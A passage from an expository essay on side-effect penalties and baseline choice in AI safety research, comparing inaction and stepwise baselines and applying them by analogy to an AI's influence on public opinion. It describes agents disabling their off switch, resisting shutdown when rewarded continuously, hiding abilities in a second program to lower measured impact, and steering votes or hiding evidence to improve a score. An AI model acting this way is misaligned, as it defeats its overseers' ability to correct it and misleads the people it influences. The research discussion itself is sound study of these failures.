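Offsetting is sometimes desirable, though researchers treated it as a defect until Krakovna and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2020. In their example, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Closing the door is offsetting, since it undoes the agent's own earlier action. It is also what a considerate person would do. The inaction baseline encourages it because, if the agent had never left home, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would not have broken.

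Krakovna and colleagues use the task to decide which effects an agent may undo. Someone who asks an agent to take a vase off a belt wants the vase to survive, so the agent should not undo that. An agent sent to the shop opens the door only to get out. The effects of leaving it open are by-products that nobody asked for, so the agent may undo them. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives a grimmer example of bad undoing, in which an AI cures cancer and then takes steps to keep the world's annual death statistics where they were.

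The penalty fails to distinguish these cases because an unbroken vase beside the belt and an open front door are both departures from the baseline, and the agent can remove either departure by reversing what it did.

The age of a change also matters. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, think that an incentive to undo recent changes may be desirable, and that even the bad cases may do little harm in the short run. They worry more about old changes, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. An agent that closes a door ten seconds after opening it inconveniences nobody, but closing it ten years later does real damage if the family has since moved its shop into the front room. The inaction baseline gives the agent an equally strong incentive to close the door in both cases.

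### Ways to protect the achievement

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), described two repairs in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Both keep the inaction baseline, so the agent still has a reason to close the door, and use the task reward to protect the vase.

One fix is to reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. Instead of getting 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, the agent gets a reward at each step while the vase is whole. As long as that reward exceeds the penalty for the step, the agent does better by keeping the vase intact. Krakovna argues that it is fair to rely on the designer for this, because setting a task includes specifying what it should accomplish.

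The other repair is to restart the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The agent's effects are then compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing since its last reward. In the example with invented timings, the restart comes at step 3, when the vase is already off the belt. If the agent does nothing from then on, the vase stays whole, so the agent is penalized for breaking it but not for keeping it intact. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real successes. Designers often add small rewards along the way to guide learning, and each one would also trigger a restart.

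A restart can also erase something that the agent should put right. Suppose the agent earns a reward while the door is open and the wind is rising. The new baseline would start with the door open, so the vase would fall in it whatever the agent did next. To prevent this, Vika's post calls for inaction rollouts at every restart and at the end of the episode. These rollouts forecast what follows if the agent does nothing more, so that effects already on their way count against the agent before the restart removes them from the comparison.

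Armstrong and Levinstein had described a third approach three years earlier, as a way to get useful work out of a low-impact AI. In their example, people want stock-market advice and plan to announce after a year that it was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make the announcement, including some where the AI gave the advice and others where a random message happened to make them rich. Since they are rich either way, their wealth doesn't count as a deviation, and the AI has no reason to make them poor again. However, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that it would be "very dangerous" to make the announcement the AI's goal, because it is only loosely connected with what people want and somebody could make it even if the advice was bad.

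Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task stays done. First, these states can have side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it preserve the result whatever the damage. Second, many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that controls a factory, for example, receives reward gradually while the factory runs. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off, which an agent rewarded only once, at the end, would lack.

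Their own proposal uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, to separate the effects of the task from everything else. The designer marks the goal on the graph, and the agent may not reverse anything that follows from it but may reverse the rest. In the vase example, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase whole", so the agent may not break the vase. In the door example, the arrow runs from "door open" to "agent at the shop". The agent may close the door because the open door is a cause of the goal.

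This is the neatest of the fixes because it distinguishes ends from means and does not depend on the size of any reward. However, it requires a causal graph, which is easy to draw for a house with one door but harder for a more complex environment. Lindner and colleagues also limit it to tasks with a definite goal and leave other tasks as an open problem.

Arbital describes a further difficulty for any rule that exempts the consequences of success. Suppose someone asks an AI to paint all cars pink, and it uses paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. People noticing that their cars are pink and the machines spreading are both consequences of success, so the rule would exempt both. Deciding which consequences are acceptable requires a judgement about good and bad, which the side-effect penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

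### Closing a gap in public opinion

Applying this work to public opinion is again an analogy. In the imaginary country, the inaction baseline measures the AI's effect correctly, giving a difference of 10 points in year 10, which is what the AI added.

The problem arises when a regulator rewards the system for closing the gap. To do that, the system has to bring support down from 60% to 50%, which means persuading a sixth of the norm's supporters to abandon it. Suppose the norm is that employers should publish what they pay. People asked the AI about it, read the research it found for them, checked the figures and changed their minds. The system can now raise its score by making that research harder to find. By year 10, some employers may also have rebuilt their pay scales, and some workers may have chosen jobs based on published figures, so Naiff and Goel's warning about old changes applies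 too.

Closing the gap doesn't give people back the views they would have had. Suppose the AI won over 10% of the population and turned nobody against the norm. Now 60% of the population support the norm, made up of 50% who would have supported it anyway and 10% who would not. Nobody can tell the two groups apart, so the system turns supporters against the norm at random until 50% remain. About 8.3% of the population would have supported the norm without AI but no longer do, and another 8.3% support it but would not have. The gap in the totals is zero, but nearly 17% of the population now hold a different view from the one they would have held without AI, up from 10% before the correction. An AI that keeps death rates constant after curing cancer makes the same mistake, because the people who die are not the people it saved.

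In other cases, most people would want an AI to steer back. Suppose that without AI, about a quarter of parents would support each of four approaches to bringing up children. With AI, 85% support one approach and 5% support each of the others, because most parents ask similar assistants and get similar advice. The parents wanted help with a child who wouldn't sleep, and none of them asked for everyone to think alike. Like the open door, the loss of variety is a by-product of something people did want. An assistant could help undo it by describing the neglected approaches again and explaining what their supporters see in them.

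The two cases differ in how the change came about and in how the assistant could reverse it. The assistant can restore variety by giving people more to consider, but it can reduce support for published pay only by arguing against a view that people reached for good reasons, or by hiding those reasons. Variety can also shrink because people have learned something. If one of the four approaches involved giving babies a sleeping syrup later found to be poisonous, its disappearance is an improvement. So whether to reverse a change depends on why it happened, which the assistant can't infer from the size of the gap.

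A deviation measure that counts only losses could help tell these cases apart. In the pay example, 40% of adults still oppose the norm, so neither view has become hard to find and the measure would register little. It would register a lot in the childcare example, where three approaches are close to dying out. Counting only losses is also what saved the vase, and it has the same weakness here. Because the measure ignores reversible changes, it would register nothing if the AI had won its 10 points by flattering people and they could easily change their minds again.

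In the comments under Krakovna's post, a reader asks whether the agent should treat a bad baseline differently from a good one. She replies that the baseline is meant to show "what happens by default", not what should happen, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. On that reading, the 10 points measure the AI's influence but don't show that 50% is the right level of support.

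### Could a public decision ratify a change?

On a board, the task reward marks the effects that people wanted. A society has no task reward for its values, so something else would have to mark the changes it wants to keep. A public decision, such as a referendum or a vote in parliament, could do this. If the public ratified a change, the baseline would restart from that date, much as it does when an agent earns a reward.

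Suppose the country votes on the norm at the end of year 6, and everyone votes according to their view. Actual support is 52%, so the norm passes. The new baseline starts at 52% and rises by a point a year, the rate at which support would grow without further influence from AI. In year 10 the baseline is 56% and actual support is 60%. By voting, the country has accepted 6 points of the original 10-point gap, so a system ordered to close the gap would now have reason to reverse only the other 4.

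The restarted baseline has to account for effects still to come from earlier actions, as in the open-door example. People's dependence on the AI would keep adding a point to support each year. If the new baseline assumed only that the company stopped acting after the vote, support in it would also reach 60%, and the comparison would leave out the remaining 4 points even though nobody had voted for them.

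The harder problem is that the AI's influence may decide the vote. In year 6, support in the no-AI world is 46%, so the norm would have lost. Without AI, it would not have had a majority in any year up to year 10, when support reaches exactly 50%. The vote accepted the 6 points of support that the AI added, but the norm passed only because of those points. A system that flattered or misled people into supporting the norm would get its work ratified just as easily as one that gave them good evidence.

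A system with a stake in the result would have reason to seek such a vote. Arbital describes the corresponding risk for a single AI whose programmers keep a list of permitted effects. The AI may try to influence what they put on the list, or look for effects that they are likely to permit by mistake. A referendum that restarts the baseline carries the same risk, with millions of voters in the programmers' place. Replacing the referendum with continuous polling would make the incentive permanent, since it would correspond to rewarding every state in which the task stays done. The system would then do well for as long as people approved, and it would have reason to oppose both a second vote and its own withdrawal.

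One response is to ask whether people in the no-AI world would have approved the change. This follows the logic of Armstrong and Levinstein's announcement, which they consider a safe sign of success only in a world where the AI is absent and can't have engineered it. The test would catch flattery, but it would also reject published pay, because people who had never seen the research would have no reason to vote for it. More generally, it would treat any change as illegitimate if people supported it only because of something they learned from an AI.

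A better test would separate the effect of the evidence from the AI's other influence. The organisers of a citizens' panel could recruit people who have used the AI little or not at all, and have human advocates on both sides present the evidence that persuaded the AI's users. If support on the panel rose from about 46% to about 52%, the evidence would be enough to explain the change. If it stayed at 46%, something else probably changed minds in the rest of the country. This would not settle the matter, since people who avoid AI may differ from everyone else in other ways, and the advocates may have learned their arguments from an AI. But the panel might not support the change, whereas people who have already changed their minds would almost always vote for it.

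A regulator could also use the gap to start such an inquiry instead of treating it as a target. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt an agent to ask its designer for feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task. A regulator who found a gap of 10 points could likewise convene a panel without ordering the system to close the gap. The regulator should also keep the original baseline on file after a restart. A system that optimises a score needs a single number, but a public record can show both the 10 points since the release and the 4 since the vote.

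Without that record, repeated ratification could hide almost any amount of influence. If the country voted every year from year 6 onwards, each vote would restart the baseline, and voters would be asked to accept a gap of only one point each time. The previous year's influence would already be part of the baseline. Vika's post describes the restarted baseline as a hybrid between inaction and stepwise inaction. The more often it restarts, the closer it gets to stepwise inaction.

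## The stepwise inaction baseline: effects that become the new normal

The stepwise inaction baseline restarts after every action and leaves out only the agent's last one. Everything the agent did earlier is included on both sides of the comparison. Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline to stop agents from destroying a vase they had just rescued.

In the earlier example, the agent lifts the vase off the belt at step 3 and can put it back at step 6. If the penalty is 1 (times β) for any action that changes whether the vase survives, the agent is penalized at step 3, because the vase would otherwise have broken. At step 4, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase already stands safely beside the belt. The vase will now survive unless the agent puts it back, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving it there. Putting it back is penalized again, because that breaks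 a vase that would have survived.

| What the agent does | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and keeps it | 50 − 16β | 50 − β |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 50 − 3β | 50 − 2β |

With the stepwise baseline, keeping the vase beats putting it back for any β above zero. The penalty for each change applies only once, at the step where the agent makes it, so the agent has no recurring penalty to escape by putting the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their experiments. They tried eight versions of the deviation measure on the vase board, and the agent kept the vase safe with all of them, including those with which it had put the vase back under the inaction baseline.

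Turner and colleagues write the penalty for taking an action in a given state as

Σ |Qᵢ(state, action) − Qᵢ(state, noop)|

Each Qᵢ is the most the agent could go on to earn from one auxiliary reward, which is unrelated to its task. They used 30 of these rewards, generated at random, and divided the sum by the total of the Qᵢ values after a noop so that the size of the rewards would not matter. If the action is itself a noop, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero, whatever the agent did before.

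Researchers still build on this comparison. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from Turner and colleagues' penalty and adjusts its scale while the system runs, to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

### A vase dropped from a tower

Vika's post on baselines gives a simple case in which the stepwise comparison fails. An agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air and still whole, so comparing the worlds with and without the drop shows no broken vase in either. When the vase hits the ground a few steps later, the agent's last action is something else, such as turning away from the window. The vase would have broken even if the agent had skipped that action, so the baseline now includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for it.

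Turner and colleagues calculate how much a penalty can miss in this way. In their example, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the off switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent stays on, so with their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the penalty should reflect the difference between 250 points and being switched off. But the formula compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and an agent that waits can still disable it at the next step. Waiting is therefore worth 249 points, and the penalty is 1.

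In their experiments, an agent that used this one-step comparison disabled the switch. It left the switch alone only when the researchers set the penalty's scale so high that it would no longer have reached a goal in any task. Another agent used the same baseline but forecast events up to the ninth step. It left the switch alone and was the only one of the seven agents to behave well on all five boards.

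### Forecasting what an action has set going

These forecasts are inaction rollouts. The designer simulates what would happen from the actual state and from the baseline state if the agent did nothing, then compares the results. Once the agent has dropped the vase from the tower, the vase breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the rollout from the baseline state, so the agent receives the penalty for the damage as soon as it lets go.

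Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. This is easy to compute, but it misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the rollouts at every step and give later steps less weight. For a state s and one source of value, such as the ability to reach a particular situation, they define the rollout value

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(s after 1 step) + γ² · V(s after 2 steps) + …]

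V is the value of a single state, and the agent takes the noop at every step of the rollout. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. The deviation is then

Σ w · f(RV(baseline state) − RV(actual state))

The sum runs over all sources of value, and w is the weight of each. The function f either counts only losses, by replacing negative differences with zero, or counts both losses and gains, by taking the absolute value of the difference.

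For the falling vase, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. In the baseline the vase stays whole, so its rollout value is 1. If the dropped vase breaks after n steps, its rollout value is 1 − γⁿ, and the deviation is γⁿ. With γ at 0.99, the penalty is 0.97 for a vase that breaks after 3 steps and 0.37 for one that breaks after 100. The forecast includes every effect, but an agent can reduce the penalty for damage by delaying it. Naiff and Goel point out that if the forecast ends at a fixed step, someone has to make sure the window is long enough to include the delayed effects.

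### The car at the red light

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets the effect in motion, but they give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. In the example from Vika's post, a self-driving car has to get from A to B along a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless it does something else. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

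When the car accelerates, the rollout shows what would follow if it did nothing more. It would run the red light and hit the pedestrian, so the car is penalized when it sets off. By the time it reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default. Carrying on now matches the baseline and brings no penalty, while braking departs from the baseline and may be penalized again.

Suppose hitting the pedestrian counts as a deviation of 100. The table leaves out small differences, such as where the car ends up, and counts each deviation once.

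| What the car does | Stepwise, losses and gains | Stepwise, losses only | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sets off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets off and runs the light | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sets off and brakes | 200 | 100 | 0 |

If the measure counts both losses and gains, saving the pedestrian incurs as large a penalty as hitting them. If it counts only losses, braking adds no penalty but avoids none either, so a car rewarded for reaching B quickly will run the light. A higher β can keep the car at home, but no value of β makes it set off and then brake. The inaction baseline does, because it compares the outcome with a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive.

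Armstrong drew a different lesson from the example, arguing in a comment on the post that a penalty has to take into account what effects mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should handle that difference by giving the pedestrian more weight. The problem with the baseline is that it gives the agent no incentive to undo an effect it has set up, whether large or small. The table supports her, since changing 100 to 1 or to 10,000 would not change the order of the rows.

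The open front door from the previous section has the same structure. An agent with a stepwise baseline is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, because in the rollout the wind comes in and knocks the vase over. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 that designers run the baseline from the start of the episode, although their own earlier experiments had favoured the stepwise version.

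Lindner and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rollout, which assumes that the agent will do nothing after its current action. An agent considering a jump, for example, has to forecast the jump without a landing. They suggest that the forecast should follow the agent's actual policy instead. A car that plans to brake would then receive no penalty for the pedestrian when it sets off. With a measure that counts only losses, the plan to brake would receive a penalty of 0 and the plan to run the light a penalty of 100, which is the right order. But as described earlier, measures that count only losses can leave an agent free to disable its off switch.

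### An agent that would pay to limit itself

Armstrong also argued, in another comment on Vika's post, that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. An ordinary reward-maximiser has no reason to do this outside games with other players, because its later self will maximise the same reward.

A small invented example shows how the conflict arises. An agent earns 20 points for reaching a blue square four steps to the east. A red button lies just south of the middle square on its path. The button doesn't affect the task reward, but the agent's penalty uses attainable utility, and the single auxiliary reward is 16 points for standing on the button. This auxiliary reward loses half its value for each step the agent still has to take to reach the button. The task reward is not discounted.

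| Square | Steps to the red button | Attainable auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |
| Middle | 1 | 8 |
| Fourth | 2 | 4 |
| Blue | 3 | 2 |

At each step the agent loses points equal to the difference between what it could earn from its new square and what it could earn if it had stayed put. It loses 2, 4, 4 and 2 points on the way to the blue square, which leaves it with 8 of its 20 points. If someone offers at the start to block the southward move from the middle square, which is the only way to the button, accepting brings a penalty of 2 points, because the attainable reward drops from 2 to 0. The attainable reward then stays at 0, so the agent loses nothing more and keeps 18 points. The agent would therefore give up as much as 10 points to block a move it never planned to make.

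On the middle square, the agent would refuse the same offer even if it didn't have to give up any points in exchange. Blocking the move there would lose it 8 points, while walking on to the blue square loses it only 6. The agent's preferences change over time, although it places no value on the button at either point.

The conflict arises because the penalty depends on what the agent *could* do. If the deviation depended only on the previous and current states, the penalty would work like an ordinary reward for moving between states, and the agent would gain nothing by limiting itself. Branching from the previous state therefore does not by itself cause time inconsistency, and attainable utility can cause it with other baselines too. The practical danger is that an agent can lower its measured impact by only appearing to give up abilities, for instance while a second program it has built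 keeps them.

### The imaginary country, one action at a time

By analogy, the company in the imaginary country takes only one action, releasing the system at the start of year 1. Its influence grows later because people depend on the system.

Without rollouts, the comparison at the end of year 1 is between 42% support with the release and 41% without it, a difference of 1 point. In years 2 through 10 the company does nothing, so skipping its action would make no difference and the penalty is zero. The ten yearly penalties add up to 1 point, although actual support ends up 10 points higher than in the no-AI world.

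With rollouts to year 10, the comparison at release is between forecasts of 60% and 50%, so the company receives a 10-point penalty at once. That total is correct, but reaching it requires someone to foresee ten years of dependence on the day of the release. If the forecast stopped at year 5, the penalty would be 5 points. If the forecasters missed the dependence altogether, the stepwise baseline would give them no later chance to correct the mistake, because each later review covers only what the company did since the last one.

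Suppose the company makes a repair at the start of year 4 that ends the dependence. By then support has reached 46%. It then grows by only 1 point a year and reaches 53% in year 10. Without the repair, it would have reached 60%, which is 7 points higher. A measure of absolute differences counts all 7 points against the company.

| What the company does | Charge without rollouts | Charge with rollouts to year 10 | Difference from the no-AI world in year 10 |
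|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the system and leaves it alone | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Releases the system and repairs it in year 4 | 2 | 17 | 3 |

The repair removes most of the AI's influence, yet it increases the company's penalty under either version of the baseline. Without rollouts, the increase is only 1 point, the gap between 48% and 47% at the end of year 4. A company that wanted to keep its penalties low would leave the system alone, just as the car carries on through the red light.

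Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting an agent's actual plans. If the regulator did this for a company that had planned the repair from the beginning, the forecast for year 10 would be 53%, and the penalty at release would be 3 points instead of 10. But under the absolute measure, the repair in year 4 would still add a penalty of 7 points, and skipping it would add none. A company that announced a repair and then dropped the plan would receive a penalty of 3 points for an influence of 10. The regulator would have to go back and penalize the broken promise, which a purely stepwise review never does.

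It seems natural to subtract points from the company's penalty for the repair. Naiff and Goel describe a similar proposal, which penalizes the change in distance from a baseline since the previous step, rather than the distance itself at every step. Without discounting, these penalties add up to the distance at the end. Measured against the no-AI world, the company would receive 1 penalty point in each of the first three years and none after the repair, for a total of 3.

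However, a system that gets credit for narrowing the gap will also get credit for turning people against published pay. The stepwise baseline avoided offsetting by giving no credit for undoing anything. Any rule that restores the credit has to distinguish repairs from harmful reversals, which is the problem the inaction baseline left unsolved.

### Comparing each release with the one before

A developer who tests a new model against its predecessor is using something close to a stepwise baseline. One group of users gets the new version, another keeps the old one, and the developer looks for differences. If the new version makes people noticeably more hostile to some minority, the test may reveal this before everyone has the new version. But it can't detect effects that both versions share. In the imaginary country, an update in year 5 that left the dependence unchanged would pass, because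 both groups would be equally dependent on the system.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company releases a new version every year for ten years, and each version adds 1 point of support that the previous version would not have added. A regulator who investigates only releases that shift opinion by more than 2 points would approve all ten, and support would end up 10 points higher than without them. The regulator could find the total by adding up the ten test results, but only if every test had measured its small difference accurately.

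Ordinary surveys are not precise enough for this. With 1,000 respondents in each group and support near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points in either direction, so a true difference of 1 point would usually go undetected. A reviewer could correctly report "no significant change" ten times in a row by the usual statistical standard while support moved by 10 points. Comparing the first version with the last would probably detect the shift.

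The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this problem in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), and named it "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists, he argued, treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. Over a century, a sea can lose most of its fish even though no generation records more than a moderate decline.

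Later research found evidence of this among fishers. For *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005), Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. Asked which once-abundant species were now depleted, the old fishers named five times as many as the young ones. Fish populations in the gulf had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years, so although old fishers may exaggerate the catches of their youth, that alone can't explain the young fishers' lower expectations.

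AI reviews can resemble the fisheries case Pauly described, in that people replace an old reference with a newer one that already contains part of the change. Pauly's scientists did so because they had not seen the earlier stocks and gave little weight to old accounts of them. An AI developer can store every old model and survey, so a company that compares only neighbouring versions does so by choice. A review that always uses the latest model as its reference can also change baselines much faster than a fishery does, because a new model may arrive within months, while a new generation of scientists takes decades.

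Records solve only part of the problem when a society's values change. A reviewer can look up how many people supported a norm ten years ago. But reviewers also have to judge which shifts are large or strange enough to investigate, and they learn to judge this in the same society as everyone else. If people have gradually become comfortable with AI systems advising them on whom to marry, the reviewers may not think to ask about it.

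### The case for stepwise review

The stepwise baseline has a practical advantage over both repairs to the inaction baseline because an agent can compute it from just the previous state and a model of what follows from doing nothing. In the post, Vika calls this the Markov property: the path by which the world reached that state doesn't matter. Computing the inaction baseline requires knowing how long the agent has been running and simulating an alternative history of that length. Naiff and Goel similarly describe the version that looks ahead as predicting what an action will cause, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct a past that never happened.

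For a society, this difference is greater still. Nobody can observe the world without AI, but last year's model still exists, and a developer can randomly assign people to use it. This gives the developer a control group without requiring a theory of how the country would have developed without AI. The method works less well when users influence one another. If people with the new version talk to people with the old one, the opinions of both groups shift and the measured difference shrinks. Even so, few other questions about AI's effect on values can be tested by experiment.

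Stepwise review also doesn't require anyone to undo settled change. Turner and colleagues describe the baseline as assuming that the world continually rearranges itself in response to the agent's actions, and they wanted it to allow for people's reactions. Returning to the opinions of the no-AI world would disrupt the pay scales and careers that people have built around published pay, and a stepwise baseline gives a system no reason to try. This matters most when the baseline serves as a scoring rule, since a historian can use the no-AI world as a comparison without disrupting anyone's pay.

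Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. Within those steps, this works like an inaction baseline, so it rewards the agent for closing doors it has opened but also permits bad offsetting. It misses effects that appear after the last step, but Naiff and Goel think the compromise may still be worthwhile.

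In the imaginary country, a regulator could review the company every five years and compare actual support with what it would have been had the company done nothing since the last review. In year 5 the difference is 5 points if the company has left the system alone and 3 points if it made the repair in year 4, so the company now has a reason to make the repair. But if it doesn't, the second review starts from a society that already depends on the AI. If the company then does nothing in years 6 to 10, actual support and the baseline are both 60%, and the regulator finds no difference. Half of the AI's influence still goes uncounted, because "doing nothing" from year 6 means letting everyone keep using the system.

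## What counts as doing nothing, and who does it

Both inaction baselines need a definition of doing nothing. If doing nothing means letting the system keep running, a company that does this has a measured effect of zero. A regulator who defined it as withdrawing the system, or as never having released it, would get a different answer. The choice can completely change the result for a country, but it hardly matters in a gridworld, where the board looks much the same whether the robot stands still, is switched off or never arrives.

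### Never arriving, standing still or driving on

Armstrong and Levinstein define inaction as the AI never being turned on. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but takes the noop at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ, since an agent's mere presence may affect its surroundings. For example, people have to squeeze past a robot in a narrow corridor even if it takes only noops. Another option is a default policy, which is simple behavior that the designer trusts to be harmless, such as keeping a car in its lane.

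If inaction means that the AI was never turned on, someone has to work out what people would have done without it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's set-up, an unlucky accident blocks the start signal. They admit in a footnote that people would probably try again, in which case the supposed world without the AI would have the same AI, started a few minutes later. Turner raised a similar problem in the discussion under his post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*. He said that people might conclude that the design doesn't work and build a different AI, and he thought they were unlikely to give up on the idea altogether.

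Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds then comes from the AI's decisions. But they worry that news that the AI had done anything at all might spread and affect economic policy or even philosophy. Any useful action would then have a large impact, and no penalty scale would allow useful work while preventing harm.

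Noops avoid these questions, but they are safe only where nothing bad happens when the agent stops. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. The stepwise baseline has this problem at every moment of the journey. The inaction baseline also has it if the agent takes over from a human mid-drive, because the comparison then starts with a moving car that nobody is steering.

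An unsafe noop also distorts the penalty for the agent's other actions. Krakovna and colleagues observe that on a winding road, the default outcome of a noop is always a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the opposite error on the same road, where the agent can be penalized repeatedly for turning the wheel because each turn prevents a crash. The deviation measure determines which error is worse. A measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize the agent for the spilled coffee, while one that also counts gains penalizes it for staying on the road.

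For a car, following the road would be a better default than a noop, but Krakovna and colleagues say such a default is hard to define without reference to a particular task. Experts could write a safe policy by hand, although Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the real agent with it. This would handle the coffee example, but someone would have to decide what is normal, and noops were attractive partly because they seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

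Naiff and Goel mention an empty string as a possible way for a chatbot to do nothing. An empty reply is harmless if the user wanted a limerick, but it could put the user at risk if they asked whether two medicines are safe to take together.

### Empty roads

Krakovna and Rohin Shah argued about driving in the online comments on a Future of Life Institute podcast (2020) featuring Shah. They were discussing what makes people feel affected by others, which may not be what a penalty should measure.

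Shah objected that the stepwise baseline compares ordinary traffic with a world in which the other drivers have all suddenly lost consciousness. By that standard, everyone who keeps driving normally has an enormous effect on everyone else. Krakovna replied that the inaction baseline would compare a driver with one who had never left the garage. Shah then asked when the inaction should begin. A training episode has a first step, but a person's life has no obvious equivalent. The driver could have stayed at home this morning, or never learned to drive. Shah also pointed out that if nobody ever leaves the garage, the roads are always empty, so compared with that baseline, other drivers constantly affect a person by preventing them from driving at 120 miles an hour.

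Shah preferred to compare drivers with what people expect of them. Normal driving would then count as having almost no effect, while passing out at the wheel would count as having a large one. Krakovna answered that this is also a counterfactual, and that it requires a lot of information from people, whose expectations may be inconsistent. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to put it into code, and thought that perhaps no natural baseline exists.

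A no-AI world is a useful baseline for measuring AI's total effect on a society's values, but it can't show whether one company's system behaves worse than people have a right to expect. Similarly, empty roads are a useful baseline for measuring how much traffic delays you, but not for judging whether the driver behind you is reckless. A baseline of expectations might help judge the company's system, but expectations adapt. By year 10, people in the imaginary country may regard the AI's influence as part of ordinary life, and all 10 points would then count as normal.

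Shah's question about when inaction begins also has no obvious answer for AI. A no-AI world that branches off before search engines and spam filters is very different from one that branches off before chatbots. Even with a single company and a known release date, the result depends on when the company stops acting and what stopping involves. The table applies four definitions of inaction to the imaginary country. In the third row, employers rely on the system to keep their published pay scales in order. When it disappears, the scales become disorganized and support for the norm drops by 8 points.

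| What "doing nothing" means | Support in year 10 had the company done nothing | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never releasing the system | 50% | 10 points |
| Withdrawing it after year 5, without disruption | 55% | 5 points |
| Withdrawing it after year 5, with disruption | 47% | 13 points |
| Leaving it running after year 5 | 60% | 0 |

The 13 points are more than everything the AI added in ten years because they include the shock of losing it. Naiff and Goel argue that, for agents in general, a baseline of future inaction leads to harm wherever sudden interruption is harmful. Sudden interruption would probably harm a country that has reorganised its offices and schools around AI. Switching the AI off today would show how people cope with losing something they depend on, but it would not bring back the habits and institutions of a country where AI had never arrived.

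### When every action changes everything

Even with an agreed definition of inaction, a small action can change almost everything that follows. What someone eats for breakfast, for example, could end up deciding an election. If an agent compares a single history in which it acts with a single history in which it doesn't, nearly every action will appear to have large effects.

Lindner and colleagues note that this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving about. If only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects, penalizing them heavily hardly hinders the agent's work. Better forecasting makes the problem worse, because an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee more consequences. Describing the world in less detail helps only a little, since even a coarse description would include a storm.

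Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of forecasts is meant to avoid this. In one version, the penalty is

max |P(V given AI on) − P(V given AI off)|

where V is one possible combination of answers to a very long list of questions about the world, and the maximum runs over all combinations.

Suppose the only question on the list is whether it will rain in a certain town on a certain day next month. A robot crosses a yard and stirs the air. It rains that day in the simulated history with the crossing but not in the one without it, so comparing the two histories gives the largest possible difference. But if the chance of rain is 30% either way, comparing the probabilities gives a difference of 0. If the robot seeds the clouds and raises the chance to 80%, the difference is 0.5.

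An agent that could predict the weather perfectly would put every probability at 0 or 1, and the original problem would return. Lindner and colleagues suggest averaging over disturbances the agent doesn't cause, such as gusts of wind, to keep the probabilities away from those extremes.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by how easy it is to detect. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. For an AI, the measure would be how many randomly chosen facts about the future someone would need before the evidence favoured "on" over "off", or the reverse, by ten to one. The fewer facts needed, the greater the impact.

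Applying this to collective values involves both a distribution of values across people and a distribution of probabilities across possible histories. Suppose that wars, scandals and other accidents could move support for the norm by up to 8 points in either direction by year 10, with or without AI. The forecast is then 42% to 58% without AI and 52% to 68% with it. The centres are 10 points apart, as before, but actual support of 55% would be compatible with both forecasts.

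A researcher who averages over possible scandals in the world without the AI has to do the same for the world with it. Otherwise, a scandal that actually happened would count as an effect of the AI.

If effects are measured as changes in probability, an effect that nobody could have foreseen counts as no effect. This is reasonable in a penalty, since an agent can't avoid what it can't predict. It works less well for a historian who wants to know why a close referendum went the way it did.

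### Effects that pass through others

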